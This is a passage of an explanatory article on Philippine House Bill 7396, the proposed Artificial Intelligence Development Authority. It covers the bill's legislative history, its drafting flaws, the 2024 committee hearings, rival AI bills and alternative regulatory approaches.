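# Philippine House Bill 7396 and the proposed Artificial Intelligence Development Authority

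## What is House Bill 7396, and why was it filed?

House Bill 7396 would have created the Artificial Intelligence Development Authority (AIDA), a Philippine government agency under the Office of the President, to promote and regulate artificial intelligence (AI). Rep. Robert Ace Barbers of Surigao del Norte filed the bill in the House of Representatives on 1 March 2023. A House committee took it up in 2024, but the 19th Congress (2022 to 2025) ended without passing it.

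Journal News' *‘Superbody’ to promote AI in PH proposed* gave the bill's full title as "An Act Promoting the Development and Regulation of AI in the Philippines". Press accounts differ on its short title, the name used for everyday citation. The technology site Technobaboy called it the Artificial Intelligence Development Authority Act. ABS-CBN's *Govt agencies back creation of body to develop, regulate AI*, a report on the 2024 hearing, called it the Artificial Intelligence Development and Regulation Act of the Philippines. *AI regulation underway in Congress*, a lawyer's newspaper column (Espinosa, 2024), used another variant that omits the word "Regulation".

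The ABS-CBN version is correct. It matches Digital Policy Alert's *Introduced Artificial Intelligence Development and Regulation Act of the Philippines (HB7396)*, a tracker entry that cites the official House document, and Section 1 of House Bill 73, the 2025 refiling, in Policy Observatory's *HB-00073* (2025). House Bill 5158, from the 20th Congress, is separate from both bills but has almost the same name.

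### How a bill becomes law

*Article VI* (1986) of the Philippine Constitution gives legislative power to a Congress made up of the House of Representatives and a 24-member Senate. A bill has to pass both chambers.

Under the *Rules of the House of Representatives* for the 19th Congress, a member signs a bill and files it with the Secretary General, who gives it a number. The Committee on Rules, acting through the Majority Leader, decides which committee should study it. First reading follows within three session days and consists of the bill's number, title and author's name. The Speaker then refers the bill to the committee without debate.

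A bill generally goes only to the committee whose field it "directly and principally" concerns. If the bill spends public money, that committee must also send it to the Committee on Appropriations for the funding part. The right committee for an AI agency was not obvious. The Committee on Science and Technology covers research, technology transfer and science education, and the Committee on Information and Communications Technology covers computers, software and networks, but neither committee's description mentions AI.

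In July 2023, *Lawmaker seeks to regulate use of AI technologies* (Andrade, 2023) reported that House Bill 7396 had been referred to the Science and Technology committee. But the ICT committee discussed the bill and three other House bills on 20 March 2024, according to a notice from NCPAG, the public administration college of the University of the Philippines. Either the House moved the bill in between, which the rules permit if a committee chair asks in writing, or the newspaper named the wrong committee.

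The committee stage matters most. *Legislative Process*, the Senate of the Philippines' guide to procedure in both chambers, describes the Senate's committees as "little legislatures" that determine the fate of most proposals. A House committee gives at least three days' public notice of a hearing and invites resource persons, typically from government agencies, business and universities. When several bills cover the same subject, the committee may set up a small technical working group (TWG) to merge or redraft them with help from agencies and outside experts.

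The result is often a substitute bill, a single text that replaces all the originals. Under House rules, every author of an original bill becomes an author of the substitute, in order of filing. If the originals conflict, the principal author is the member whose provisions the committee has substantially adopted. A member can therefore be listed as an author of the law even if the central idea of their bill was dropped.

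If a majority of the committee members present approve a text, the committee files a report and the bill moves towards the full House. If they reject it, the committee tables it and notifies the author. If the committee does not act for more than 30 session days, any member can start a motion to discharge the committee, but the motion needs signatures from one fifth of all House members before it can go on the calendar.

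The main debate takes place on second reading. The committee's chair, or another member acting for the committee, opens with a sponsorship speech, other members speak for and against the bill, and the House votes after dealing with amendments. On third reading, members can no longer amend the text, and each one votes by name. The three readings must fall on separate days, and members must have printed copies of the final version three days before the last vote. The president can lift those two requirements by certifying that a public calamity or emergency makes the bill urgent.

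The bill then goes to the Senate, where it goes through the same committee and reading stages. If the two chambers approve different versions, a bicameral conference committee negotiates a common text, which both chambers must approve. The president then signs or vetoes the bill. If the president does neither within 30 days, it becomes law. Congress can override a veto by a vote of two thirds of all the members of each chamber.

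### Why unfinished bills lapse

All of this has to happen within three years. House members serve three-year terms, and under the House rules, all unfinished business terminates when a Congress ends. Section 123 of the *Rules of the Senate* likewise ends pending matters with the Congress and allows the next one to take them up only "as if presented for the first time".

The Supreme Court addressed the Senate rule in *Neri v. Senate* (2008). According to Alburo Alburo and Associates Law Offices, the Senate of each Congress conducts its day-to-day business separately from that of the previous Congress. An unpassed bill therefore lapses once the new members take over. Someone has to refile it, and it starts over at first reading with a new number.

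The House allows one shortcut, under which the committee can approve a bill by a simple majority, as a matter already reported, if the House passed it on third reading in the preceding Congress and now counts it as a priority. The shortcut does not apply to a bill that never left committee. A bill can also lapse after the House passes it. Reganit's *FOI, divorce among bills refiled in House of Representatives* reports that the House approved bills on freedom of information and on divorce in the 17th Congress, but the Senate did not pass them, and they were refiled in the 18th.

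Most House bills lapse, as House Bill 7396 did. ABS-CBN's *House to tackle key measures in remaining days of 19th Congress* reports that House members filed 11,506 bills between July 2022 and late May 2025. It also lists 280 Republic Acts, as Philippine statutes are called, of which 187 were local laws and 93 were national. That is about one national law for every 124 House bills, though the ratio somewhat exaggerates the failure rate because one law can absorb several bills. The lapse of House Bill 7396 is therefore weak evidence, on its own, of opposition to it.

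### The agencies and laws already in place

Several government bodies were already involved in the field AIDA would have joined. AIDA would have been placed under the Office of the President, the executive office that directly supports the president, rather than within an ordinary department. The two departments with the closest interest were the Department of Science and Technology (DOST), which leads the government's work on research and development, and the Department of Information and Communications Technology (DICT), which looks after digital infrastructure and digital government. DICT also wrote the National Cybersecurity Plan for 2023 to 2028, but its authority over private companies was less clear. An industry representative told the House in 2024 that DICT had no regulatory power at all.

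The National Privacy Commission (NPC), which administers the country's data protection law, did have such power, but only over personal data. The Department of Trade and Industry already had its own National AI Strategy Roadmap when Barbers proposed an agency to write an AI plan.

The Philippines had no general AI statute. Espinosa wrote in September 2024 that no Philippine law specifically regulated AI, and more than a year later the law firm SyCip Salazar Hernandez & Gatmaitan reached the same conclusion in *Philippines Seeks To Find A Footing In AI Regulation* (2025). Anyone who built or used AI in 2023 had to work out which general laws applied, and two mattered most.

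The Data Privacy Act of 2012 (Republic Act 10173) governs the processing of personal data, including by automated means, so it applies to AI systems that collect, store or analyse information about identifiable people. SyCip Salazar Hernandez & Gatmaitan note that organisations that run automated data processing in the Philippines must register those systems with the NPC. The commission issued its specific guidance on AI, Advisory No. 2024-04, only after Barbers had filed his bill. The Act has little bearing on an AI system that gives bad forecasts of floods or crop yields without using personal data.

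The Cybercrime Prevention Act of 2012 punishes offences such as illegal access to computers, computer-related fraud and identity theft, and prosecutors can use it whether or not the offender used AI. But it applies after a crime has been committed. It does not require a developer to test a system before release, or a bank to explain why its software refused a loan.

Other general laws cover some uses of AI. SyCip Salazar Hernandez & Gatmaitan list the Constitution, the Civil Code and the Labor Code, with their principles against discrimination and abuse of rights. They also list a statute on the online sexual abuse of children that bears on deepfakes, the realistic fake images and recordings that AI can produce. Espinosa named the Data Privacy Act and the Intellectual Property Code, but considered the existing coverage minimal and too narrow for the full range of AI uses.

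In March 2023, the gap in Philippine law on AI was mainly in regulation, because Congress had done more to encourage technology than to regulate it. The Philippine Innovation Act and a 2019 law on start-ups support new products and firms. A 2022 act covers digital skills training, and the Balik Scientist Act, which offers incentives to Filipino scientists, gives priority to emerging technologies including AI. None of these laws sets rules for how anyone may use AI.

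### Barbers's reasons

Barbers nevertheless began with the economy. In the explanatory note, the statement of purpose at the front of a Philippine bill, he wrote that AI was "rapidly transforming the global economy" and could raise productivity, improve public services and drive growth. Cruz, in *Bill seeks development, regulation of AI technology*, quotes the passage together with the warning that follows it: the "rapid phase of technological advancement" also brought risks, and the country had to deal with them if it wanted the most benefit and the least harm. ("Phase" looks like a slip for "pace", the word in the 2025 refiling.)

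The explanatory note of House Bill 73 repeats these sentences almost word for word and ends with the hope of making the Philippines a leader in responsible AI. It does not estimate the economic gain or the cost of the agency, and it cites no case of harm from AI in the Philippines. The note is a reasonable enough argument for acting, but it gives little help in deciding whether the country needed a new agency or only more money and powers for existing ones.

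In public, Barbers talked more about crime. *Philippine AI Bill Proposes Agency for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), published by Inquirer Tech on 13 March, translates his remark in Filipino that new AI technologies "will surely entice some people to use them for evil ends". In the longer version in Journal News, he said that when the internet and social media platforms such as Facebook and Instagram arrived, criminals used them for financial scams, drug trafficking and extortion. He expected the same with AI and wanted an agency to act as a "watchdog".

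The comparison with social media is plausible, but it supports only part of his proposal. Scams, trafficking and extortion were already crimes in 2023. If the problem was catching people who commit them with new tools, better-equipped police and prosecutors would be a more direct answer. An AI regulator makes more sense for harms that involve no criminal, such as a biased hiring system or an automated decision that nobody can explain. The explanatory note mentions discrimination, safety and the duty to explain decisions, though Barbers said less about them to the press.

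In the Journal News report, he also named the United States, Japan, Taiwan and Singapore among the countries that had "enacted laws or issued executive fiats" to promote AI and protect their citizens from its criminal use. By the summer, he was citing the United States, Great Britain, the European Union and some Southeast Asian countries, and saying that they were rushing to draft regulations. The later claim is safer, because even the European Union, which went furthest, did not adopt its AI Act until 2024.

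At the 2024 hearing, Barbers argued that the Philippines could not be left behind. He had a case that it trailed the richer countries on his lists in investment and research. His case was weaker on institutions, since Technobaboy noted that the bill would make the Philippines one of the first countries in Southeast Asia with a dedicated AI agency. Other governments were writing strategies and draft rules, which the Philippines could also do without creating a new authority.

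The word "guardrail", which later coverage picked up, comes from Andrade's report in the Inquirer of 25 July 2023, almost five months after Barbers filed the bill and one day after the House opened its new annual session. Barbers asked policymakers to consider a body that would act as a guardrail for the use and development of AI in the country, and he called the matter urgent. Like "watchdog", the word describes only half of what he proposed, since the agency would also support AI research, help the industry grow and train Filipino workers for it.

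## What would the bill have required, and could its agency have worked as written?

House Bill 7396 would have placed few direct duties on companies. It would have created the Artificial Intelligence Development Authority (AIDA), given it wide powers over anyone who develops or deploys AI, and left it to write most of the rules. The bill could therefore have worked only if AIDA was able to carry out its role.

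The quotations and section numbers below come from the refiled House Bill 73, the Philippine House of Representatives' *An Act Promoting the Development and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The passages that lawyers and reporters quoted from the 2023 bill match it. Espinosa gave the same definition of AI, and Andrade quoted the same clause on AIDA's mandate. Digital Policy Alert recorded a registration requirement in the original, and the board that ABS-CBN described in 2024 is consistent with the later text. The only known difference is the corrected slip in the explanatory note. The 2023 wording of the penalties, funding clause and quorum rule has not been confirmed in this way and may have differed.

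### Definitions

Section 4 defines AI as the ability of machines or software to carry out tasks that "simulate human intelligence", and gives reasoning, learning, perception and problem-solving as examples. An AI system is a computer system or application that uses AI techniques, such as machine learning, to perform a task or make a decision. The definition clearly covers a chatbot or a program that recognises faces. It is less clear whether it covers older software that applies a fixed formula, because a lawyer could describe that as either simple arithmetic or problem-solving.

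The bill defines an "AI developer" as anyone who develops AI technologies, but it counts deployment as part of development, so a company that buys a finished system and puts it to use would be a developer. Yet Section 7 refers to "developers and deployers" as if they were different groups, and the bill does not define a deployer. An "AI user" is anyone who uses or benefits from an AI system, which would include nearly everyone with a phone.

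Seven of the thirteen definitions come almost word for word from the Congress of the Philippines' *Cybercrime Prevention Act of 2012* (2012): access, alteration, computer, computer program, computer system, critical infrastructure and cybersecurity. The 2012 Act uses these terms to set out offences and penalties, such as the offence of illegal access and the heavier penalty for attacking critical infrastructure. The AI bill contains no such offences, and it never uses "access", "alteration" or "critical infrastructure" after defining them.

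The bill does not define the terms on which AIDA's work would depend. Sections 5, 7 and 11 refer to "AI ethics principles", and a person could face punishment for violating these principles, but no section lists them. Section 3 comes closest, giving transparency, accountability and fairness as objectives of the Act.

### The board

AIDA would come under the administrative supervision of the Office of the President, with a Board of Trustees to govern it. The board would have five permanent members:

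- the Executive Director of the DOST's Information and Communications Technology Office (ICT Office), as chair;
- the head of the DICT's ICT Industry Development Bureau, as vice-chair;
- the head of the National Computer Center;
- one representative of the private sector;
- one representative of the universities.

It would also have seven named ex-officio members, who would serve because of another office they hold. They would come from the National Privacy Commission, the Department of Justice's Office of Cybercrime, the National Intelligence Coordinating Agency, the armed forces' Cyber Command, the police Anti-Cybercrime Group, the National Telecommunications Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The list also includes any other offices that "may be necessary".

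The chair and the head of the National Computer Center could not have taken their seats, because their offices no longer existed. The *Department of Information and Communications Technology Act of 2015* (2016) abolished both and moved their powers, staff and property to the new DICT. President Benigno Aquino III signed the law on 23 May 2016, and it allowed six months for the transfer, so both offices should have been gone by the end of 2016. Barbers filed House Bill 7396 more than six years later, and the 2025 refiling still has the same two seats.

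The government might have solved this problem by treating the DICT as the successor to both offices, but the DICT would then have held three of the five permanent seats, including the chair and vice-chair, and the DOST would have lost its only seat. This would have made the agency different from the one in the bill, and Congress would not have voted for the change.

If the two seats had stayed empty, the board would have struggled to meet. A quorum requires a majority "of the permanent members and of the ex-officio members", which most naturally means three of the five permanent members and four of the seven named ex-officio members. The three remaining permanent members would therefore have had to attend every meeting, and the bill has the board meeting once a week "or as often as necessary". The bill lets ex-officio members send a deputy but doesn't give permanent members that option. It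 also doesn't say who would choose the private-sector and university representatives, or how long they would serve. Until someone chose them, the head of a DICT bureau would have been the only permanent member.

The outdated chair probably came from the Cybercrime Prevention Act. In 2012 Congress created the Cybercrime Investigation and Coordinating Center, also under the administrative supervision of the Office of the President, and made the head of the DOST's ICT Office its chair. Congress abolished the ICT Office in 2016 and made the DICT Secretary chair of the cybercrime centre instead. Whoever drafted the AI bill seems to have missed that change.

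Much of the rest resembles the Dangerous Drugs Board under *RA 9165*, the Philippines' 2002 drugs law. That board also meets once a week or as often as necessary, and it recommends an executive director and two deputies, one for administration and one for operations, for the president to appoint. Both texts use the phrase "implementing arm of the Board". Borrowing from an existing law is normal and often sensible, but the AI bill left out some of the parts that make the drugs board workable. Under the drugs law, the president appoints the three permanent members for fixed terms, and nine of the seventeen members make a quorum.

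The bill also gives four of AIDA's seven ex-officio seats to security offices, covering intelligence, the military, the police and cybercrime. Those four members could meet the ex-officio part of the quorum by themselves, and the other three could not meet it without at least one of them. They would not control the whole board, since they would hold only four of its twelve named seats. Their selection fits Barbers's public warnings about crime better than the bill's stated aim of helping an industry grow. The Department of Trade and Industry, which had already written an AI roadmap, has no named seat, and neither do the labour department, the central bank or any consumer group.

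Section 5 of the bill defines AIDA as an "artificial intelligence body", and nothing in the bill gives it a role in gathering intelligence. ABS-CBN reported the definition as "intelligence body", which a reader could take literally with the national intelligence agency and the military on the board.

### The secretariat and the regulatory powers

Under Section 6, a secretariat would carry out the board's decisions. Its executive director would need at least seven years' training and experience in information technology "and recently on artificial intelligence". The bill gives this person "direct control and supervision of the AIDA", although the board would govern the agency under Section 5. The president would appoint the director on the board's recommendation, so AIDA would need a working board before it could have a permanent head.

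Under Section 7, AIDA would write a national strategy for developing and regulating AI, in line with international standards. It would set ethical and legal standards, investigate violations and penalise them. It would also set data security and cybersecurity standards for AI systems, create a channel for complaints, and ensure that AI systems handled personal data in accordance with the Data Privacy Act. It would report regularly to the public on the state of AI and its effects on society, except where "national security and interest" was involved. The bill does not set how often AIDA must report, and the exception is wide enough to cover a good deal of government AI.

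Section 7(e) contains the strongest power. It would have let AIDA set licensing and certification requirements, and developers and deployers would have had to register. An agency can refuse a licence, whereas a register only lists who is doing what. The bill does not distinguish between the two, so AIDA could have required anything from a short online form to approval before launch. The bill also sets no minimum size, so the same clause would have covered a student who released a small language model and a bank that used AI to score millions of borrowers.

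The next sentence of Section 7(e) makes it a violation to disregard the regulations and guidelines "of the Council", but the bill creates no Council. The word is probably left over from another draft, and a court might well read it as AIDA, but a company facing a sanction could have objected that no such body existed. Sections 10 and 12 are also unclear, because they give funds and rule-making power to an "AI regulatory authority", while Section 4 defines an AI regulator as any agency that oversees AI.

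The bill also gives AIDA little power to investigate. It does not mention subpoenas, inspections or access to a company's models and training data. By contrast, the drugs law expressly allows its enforcement agency to issue subpoenas and take testimony under oath. AIDA could have asked a company for records, but the bill has no procedure for dealing with a refusal, suspending a dangerous system or appealing against AIDA's decisions.

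Some of AIDA's work would have overlapped with the National Privacy Commission's, and some with that of the DICT, which had received the government's cybersecurity functions under the 2016 law. Section 14 would have repealed or amended any law "inconsistent" with the bill, but it doesn't name any. The agencies, and eventually the courts, would have had to work out what had changed.

### Promoting AI and policing it

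Section 8 gives AIDA the opposite task, encouraging AI. It would fund research, build partnerships between universities, companies and government, and support training. It would promote the use of AI in public agencies and private firms, and offer incentives to developers and users who behaved responsibly. Section 9 adds international cooperation, including work on global standards.

Having AIDA both promote and regulate AI creates a conflict of interest. An agency that had paid for a project and urged companies to adopt the result would have a reason to regulate it leniently later. AIDA would also conduct its own AI research under Section 7(b), so it would meet the bill's definition of an AI developer. Read literally, the bill would require AIDA to register with itself.

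There is a practical argument for having one agency handle both promotion and enforcement, since AI specialists are scarce and expensive, and people who work with developers learn where systems fail. Philippine law already contains a milder version of this combination. In 2016 Congress gave the DICT both consumer protection and industry development, under a single heading, but not the power to license every developer in its field. AIDA would have needed some internal separation, such as different officials for grants and investigations, and the bill provides none. Its two deputies would divide the work into administration and operations, which leaves promotion and enforcement together.

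### The explanatory note and the operative text

The explanatory note describes a much stricter law than the bill's text does. According to the note, the bill requires organisations to carry out risk assessments and impact analyses before they deploy AI, and to give "meaningful explanations" of the decisions their systems make. The note also refers to provisions against discrimination and bias.

None of these duties is in the operative text, the numbered sections that would become law. Impact assessments appear once, in Section 7(a), which says the national strategy should include requirements for them. The same subsection mentions transparency in AI decision-making. There is no duty to explain an individual decision, and the words "discrimination" and "bias" do not occur. AIDA could have added all of this later, but the bill did not require it to do so by any date.

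Press coverage mostly followed the note. Journal News listed the note's protections as provisions of the bill. *Philippine AI Bill Proposes Agency for Artificial Intelligence* says that AIDA itself would carry out the risk assessments, but neither the note nor the numbered sections say this. Espinosa wrote, more accurately, that the bill had no specific provisions for putting AI regulation into operation.

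The bill also bans no uses of AI and has no risk tiers, which are categories whose rules get stricter as the possible harm increases. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes a later bill that has both risk tiers and bans, and also creates an agency called AIDA.

### Money and penalties

Section 10 requires the government to allocate funds for the Act but gives no amount. This is a weak funding provision for an agency that would have to pay for a secretariat, a licensing system and research grants. The cybercrime law, by contrast, set aside 50 million pesos a year. The 2016 law that created the DICT gave no figure either, but it funded the department from the existing budgets of the agencies absorbed into it.

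The penalties are a more serious problem. Under Section 11, anyone who violates the Act or the ethics principles would face the penalties "provided for under existing laws and regulations". This works when the conduct is already illegal. For example, a company that misused personal data could be penalized under the Data Privacy Act, as it could without the bill. But no existing law punishes a failure to register with AIDA, because the duty would be new. Section 7(e) mentions "administrative penalties and sanctions", but the bill doesn't set any amounts for them.

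AIDA might have tried to fill the gap with its own rules. Section 7(d) allows it to penalise violations, which gives some support for administrative fines, but without a stated range, those fines would have been open to challenge. AIDA could not have created criminal penalties, because Philippine law requires a statute to set them. The Cybercrime Prevention Act, the bill's model, was much clearer. It set prison terms and a minimum fine of 200,000 pesos for offences such as illegal access, and allowed fines of up to 10 million pesos for companies.

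### An example: a bank's credit-scoring model

*Where does the Philippines stand on AI regulation?* (Tupaz, Huesca and Bayongan, 2026) includes credit scoring among the areas where AI already affects Filipinos. Suppose a bank buys a model trained on past loans to predict which applicants will fail to repay, and uses its scores to approve or refuse personal loans.

The bill would cover the model because the model learns from data and supports a decision. The software company that built it would be an AI developer, and so would the bank, because deployment counts as development. The bank would also be an AI user. The Act would take effect fifteen days after publication, but very little would change for the bank then.

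| Question | Under the bill itself | Left to later AIDA rules |
|---|---|---|
| Must the bank register? | Yes, once AIDA has set the requirements | The deadline, the form and whether the bank needs a licence before launch |
| Must it test the model for errors or bias? | No | Whether to require an impact assessment, and who would review it |
| Must it tell an applicant why the model gave a low score? | No | Whether to require reasons, and in how much detail |
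| Must it protect applicants' data? | Yes, as the Data Privacy Act already requires | Any extra security standards for AI systems |
| Can an applicant complain to AIDA? | Yes, once AIDA has created a complaints channel | Time limits, procedure and possible remedies |
| What is the penalty for a violation? | Whatever existing laws provide | Possibly administrative fines, on an uncertain legal basis |

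Suppose the model gives low scores to people from a poor province because few of them had bank loans in the past, and the bank refuses a woman there who has a steady income. Before AIDA issued any rules, the bill would have changed little for her. She could have used her rights over her personal data, but the bill would not have entitled her to an explanation or a review by a human loan officer. Once a complaints channel existed, AIDA could have looked into her case, but it would still have needed a written fairness standard to judge the bank against and a penalty for breaking it.

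### The case for a short law

A short bill can be a deliberate choice, because AI changes quickly and Congress is slow. A statute full of technical rules could be out of date before it took effect. An agency can revise its standards without sending a new bill through both chambers. Section 12 also requires consultation with "relevant stakeholders" before the rules are final, which would give banks, developers and consumer groups a chance to object to bad rules.

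There is also a case for keeping the duties light. Ferrer (2026), in *AI legislation taking a wrong turn in the Philippines*, argues that Congress is trying to regulate an AI economy that the country does not have. If so, heavy obligations would mostly burden small local firms. House Bill 7396 contains few obligations itself, but it is not an especially safe answer to this concern because its licensing clause would let AIDA impose heavy ones on everybody, with no exemption for small or low-risk systems.

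The argument for flexibility is good for technical details, such as how a bank should measure bias in a credit model. But Congress needs to decide who sits on the board, what evidence the agency can demand and how large a fine it can impose, because an agency cannot safely set the limits of its own power. These decisions would not have required a long bill. The 2012 and 2016 laws also left detailed rules to agencies, but they set deadlines of 90 and 60 days for writing them, while House Bill 73 sets no deadline.

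As written, AIDA would probably have started late and spent its first months on questions about its own membership and authority. The committee could have fixed some of the faults in a few lines by replacing the abolished offices, changing "Council" to "AIDA" and adding a deadline for the rules. The budget, the penalties and the split between promotion and enforcement were harder to fix, because the House had to decide how powerful an AI regulator it wanted.

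## Why did the bill not pass in the 19th Congress?

House Bill 7396 ran out of time in committee. In May 2024, members of the House ICT committee agreed to merge it with the other AI bills. The working group assigned to merge them did not meet until January 2025, and the 19th Congress ended that June. No member appears to have explained the delay in public. Judging by these dates, slow committee work was probably the main cause, although the bills also differed on who should oversee AI.

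### The hearings of 2024

According to NCPAG, the ICT committee discussed Barbers's proposal at its 20 March 2024 meeting, together with House Bills 7913, 7983 and 9448 and two House resolutions.

House leaders had already spoken in favour of AI legislation. In January 2024, Speaker Martin Romualdez said in Davos that the Philippines would propose an AI regulatory framework for Southeast Asia when it chaired the regional bloc ASEAN in 2026. The framework would draw on the country's draft legislation, according to Reuters' *Philippines to propose ASEAN AI regulatory framework, house speaker says* (2024). The plan needed a Philippine bill, but it did not have to be the one Barbers had filed.

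The committee heard from government agencies and outside experts on 6 May. ABS-CBN reported that DICT and the departments of justice, education, agriculture, and interior and local government agreed with the bill's provisions. DICT Undersecretary Jocelle Batapa-Sigue said the country needed AI for efficiency, productivity and growth, and that the AI economy could grow by as much as $15 trillion by 2030. These are reasons to use AI, but they do not show that the Philippines needed AIDA. ABS-CBN reported no separate reasons from the other four departments.

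Another DICT undersecretary, David Almirol Jr., said the department would need a bigger budget for AI and had already lost its emerging technologies division for lack of funds. That division was an earlier and much smaller effort than the proposed authority.

DOST asked the committee to align House Bill 7396 and the other AI bills with existing laws, including those on data privacy, cybercrime and consumer protection. The request was fair because the bill's repeal clause was vague. ABS-CBN did not report anyone raising the more basic problem that two of the board's permanent seats belonged to abolished offices.

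Monchito Ibrahim, lead convenor of the Alliance of Tech Innovators for the Nation, was the only speaker in the report who opposed a new agency. He said it was too early for one and proposed giving DICT the power to regulate AI instead. He also called for a national retraining effort, warning that many workers would otherwise lose their jobs. Dominic Ligot, founder of Data Ethics PH, took no side on the agency. He suggested a code of conduct and urged the committee to act fast, because people were already committing crimes and the police lacked the means to respond.

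The members then agreed to create a technical working group to harmonise all the AI bills.

### The working group

On 27 October 2024, Barbers renewed his call for a national "super body". As Andrade (2024) reported in *Lawmaker seeks AI ‘super regulator’*, he said that DOST, the University of the Philippines and the Department of Education were producing their own AI policies, while no national agency regulated AI systematically. He emphasised the economy more than he had in 2023. In Manila Bulletin's *Hindi dapat tayo magpahuli* (roughly, "we should not be left behind"; 2024), he said that Filipinos had to embrace AI because they could not avoid it.

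Barbers was influential. Inquirer's *Solon renews bid to create ‘superbody’ to govern AI dev’t* describes him as chair of the Committee on Dangerous Drugs and overall chair of the "quad committee", a joint panel of four House committees. His work on drugs may also explain why AIDA's board looked so much like the Dangerous Drugs Board. But he did not chair the committee handling his bill. *Lawmaker seeks 'ethical AI guidelines' for tech-driven learning* (Servallos, 2025) reports that Rep. Toby Tiangco of Navotas headed it in January 2025. That month, Tiangco was urging the Department of Education to write ethical guidelines for AI in schools. Barbers had criticised this department-by-department approach, though Tiangco may have wanted a national regulator as well.

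The working group held its first meeting in the same month, about eight months after the committee agreed to create it. It then worked on a consolidated bill, according to the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025), a survey that draws on information from national parliaments. By then members had filed nine AI bills in the House. Six were comprehensive, and three covered narrower subjects such as AI in education or the public sector.

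The House does not appear to have published the group's minutes, a draft of the merged bill or a committee report. It is therefore unclear whether the group had settled on AIDA, a different body or no new body when the Congress ended and the bills lapsed.

### The rival bills

The main bills differed most in the bodies they would have created.

| Bill | Filed | New body | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
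| House Bill 7396 (Barbers) | 1 March 2023 | AIDA | Promote and regulate AI |
| House Bill 7913 (Tan) | 2 May 2023 | Philippine Council on Artificial Intelligence | Regulate AI systems |
| House Bill 7983 (Tan) | 2023 | Probably a national research centre | Develop AI |
| House Bill 9448 (Atayde) | 7 November 2023 | None reported | Protect workers from replacement by AI |
| House Bill 10385 | 13 May 2024 | Artificial Intelligence Bureau | Develop AI and prevent job losses |
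| House Bill 10944 | 18 September 2024 | Philippine Artificial Intelligence Board | Regulate AI systems |
| House Bill 11262 | After September 2024 | A separate proposal for an AIDA | Lead a national strategy and oversee ethical use |
| Senate Bill 2930 (Estrada) | 22 January 2025 | None | Train government workers |

Rep. Keith Micah Tan of Quezon filed the first direct rival, House Bill 7913. Digital Policy Alert's *Introduced Artificial Intelligence (AI) Regulation Act (HB 7913) including AI authority governance* records that it proposed a council, and Inquirer's *Philippine AI regulations and its high-tech future* says it also contained an "AI Bill of Rights" to protect people against unsafe uses. MLex's *Philippine bills on AI to be considered by legislative committee on ICT* (2024) summarises the four bills on the March agenda together. It mentions penalties for harmful and discriminatory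 systems, which probably come from House Bill 7913, and a national centre for AI research, which by elimination belongs to Tan's other bill, House Bill 7983.

A later bill, *HB 00013*, gives a better idea of how these parts might have fitted together. Romualdez, Acidre and Romualdez filed it in the next Congress and credit Tan and Rep. Juan Carlos Atayde of Quezon City with the earlier version. In it, a council under DICT guides policy, a separate board regulates, and a research centre supports innovation and training. If the 2023 bills had the same structure, they would have avoided AIDA's conflict between promoting AI and policing it, but the government would have had to staff three bodies.

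Atayde's own bill favoured technology that helps workers over technology that replaces them, as Inquirer's *House bill seeks to regulate use of AI in workplace* (2023) reported. It would also have prohibited employers from using AI as the primary basis for hiring or dismissing people. In UP College of Law's *AI has transformed from an interesting tech toy*, the law professor Emerson Bañez pointed out that the bill also restricted automation, which it defined broadly enough to include washing machines. He criticised House Bill 7983 for too narrow a definition, which focused on how people program a machine and missed the role of training data. The working group would have had to settle on a definition before it could merge the bills, because the definition determines who has to obey the law.

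House Bill 10385 was introduced a week after the May hearing. Digital Policy Alert's *Introduced Al Regulation Act (HB 10385)* describes a bureau that resembles AIDA, with tasks that include a national strategy, research and compliance checks, but that focuses more on workers. The bureau would also have had to publish a roadmap within a year, while Barbers's proposal set no such deadline. The next bill would have created another new board, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Introduced Artificial Intelligence Act (HB 10944)*.

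Two narrower bills dealt with the kind of crime Barbers had warned about, and unlike House Bill 7396, both set out an offence and a punishment. According to Espinosa, House Bill 9425 would have raised the penalties for offences such as cyber fraud and sexual harassment when the offender used a deepfake. House Bill 10567 would have required people who distribute deepfakes online to label them, with fines of 2 million to 5 million pesos for knowingly failing to do so.

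Congress could have passed the Senate bill alongside any of the others, so it was hardly a rival. In *S. No. 2930*, Senator Jinggoy Estrada (2025) proposed an AI training programme for government staff in areas such as procurement, logistics and programme management. DICT would have led the programme, with money from the annual budget, and updated the material at least every two years. The bill would in effect have given DICT more to do, but no power over private companies.

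### A new agency or a stronger DICT

Barbers was right that nobody was in charge of AI policy. *Policy Note on Artificial Intelligence* (Uy, Libre and colleagues, 2025), written at the government's economic planning agency, lists "fragmented governance frameworks" among the barriers to AI in the Philippines. A year later, Tupaz and colleagues found the work still spread across the departments of science, trade, education, planning and ICT. A single authority would have given companies one set of rules and the public one place to complain.

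However, his examples do not quite support that conclusion. The University of the Philippines had written principles for responsible AI, and a school system needs its own classroom rules whether or not a national regulator exists. If departments were failing to coordinate, a council could have brought them together without a licensing system. The trade department's existing AI strategy was another possible starting point. The engineering professor Eugene Rex Jalao hoped that Congress would adopt it, according to GMA News' *Congress urged to pass national AI policy*.

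An advantage of Ibrahim's alternative was that DICT already had offices, staff and a budget. AIDA would have had to compete with DICT for recruits, and Uy and colleagues report a shortage of data scientists, machine learning engineers and other AI specialists.

Almirol's testimony is the best reply to Ibrahim. A department with many responsibilities can drop its AI work when money is short, and DICT had just lost the relevant division this way. A statutory agency is harder to close and can make its own case for funds. Ibrahim's plan would also have needed a law, because DICT could not give itself the power to regulate. The plan would probably have been faster to carry out, but it might not have passed Congress any sooner.

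A third option, which Ferrer argued for in 2026, was for existing regulators to each handle AI in their own field, with the central bank covering credit and the labour department covering software that manages workers. The central bank had already started to do this. Uy and colleagues describe a 2022 circular that lets the institutions it supervises test new financial technology, including AI, under its supervision in a "regulatory sandbox". For the bank's credit-scoring model discussed earlier, the central bank had more relevant expertise than AIDA or DICT could have offered at first. This approach works less well for AI uses that have no obvious regulator or fall under several.

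Ibrahim had the better case on timing, because the government had not kept one division for emerging technologies running and House Bill 7396 gave no budget for the authority it proposed. But a stronger DICT also depended on Congress for money and powers, and Tupaz and colleagues found in 2026 that no law had yet named a lead institution for AI.

### Possible reasons for the delay

There is little evidence that opposition stopped the bill. Five departments supported it at the hearing, and the one reported opponent wanted the industry regulated by a different body. But officials sometimes endorse a bill in general terms without pressing for its passage, so the departments' support may not have helped much.

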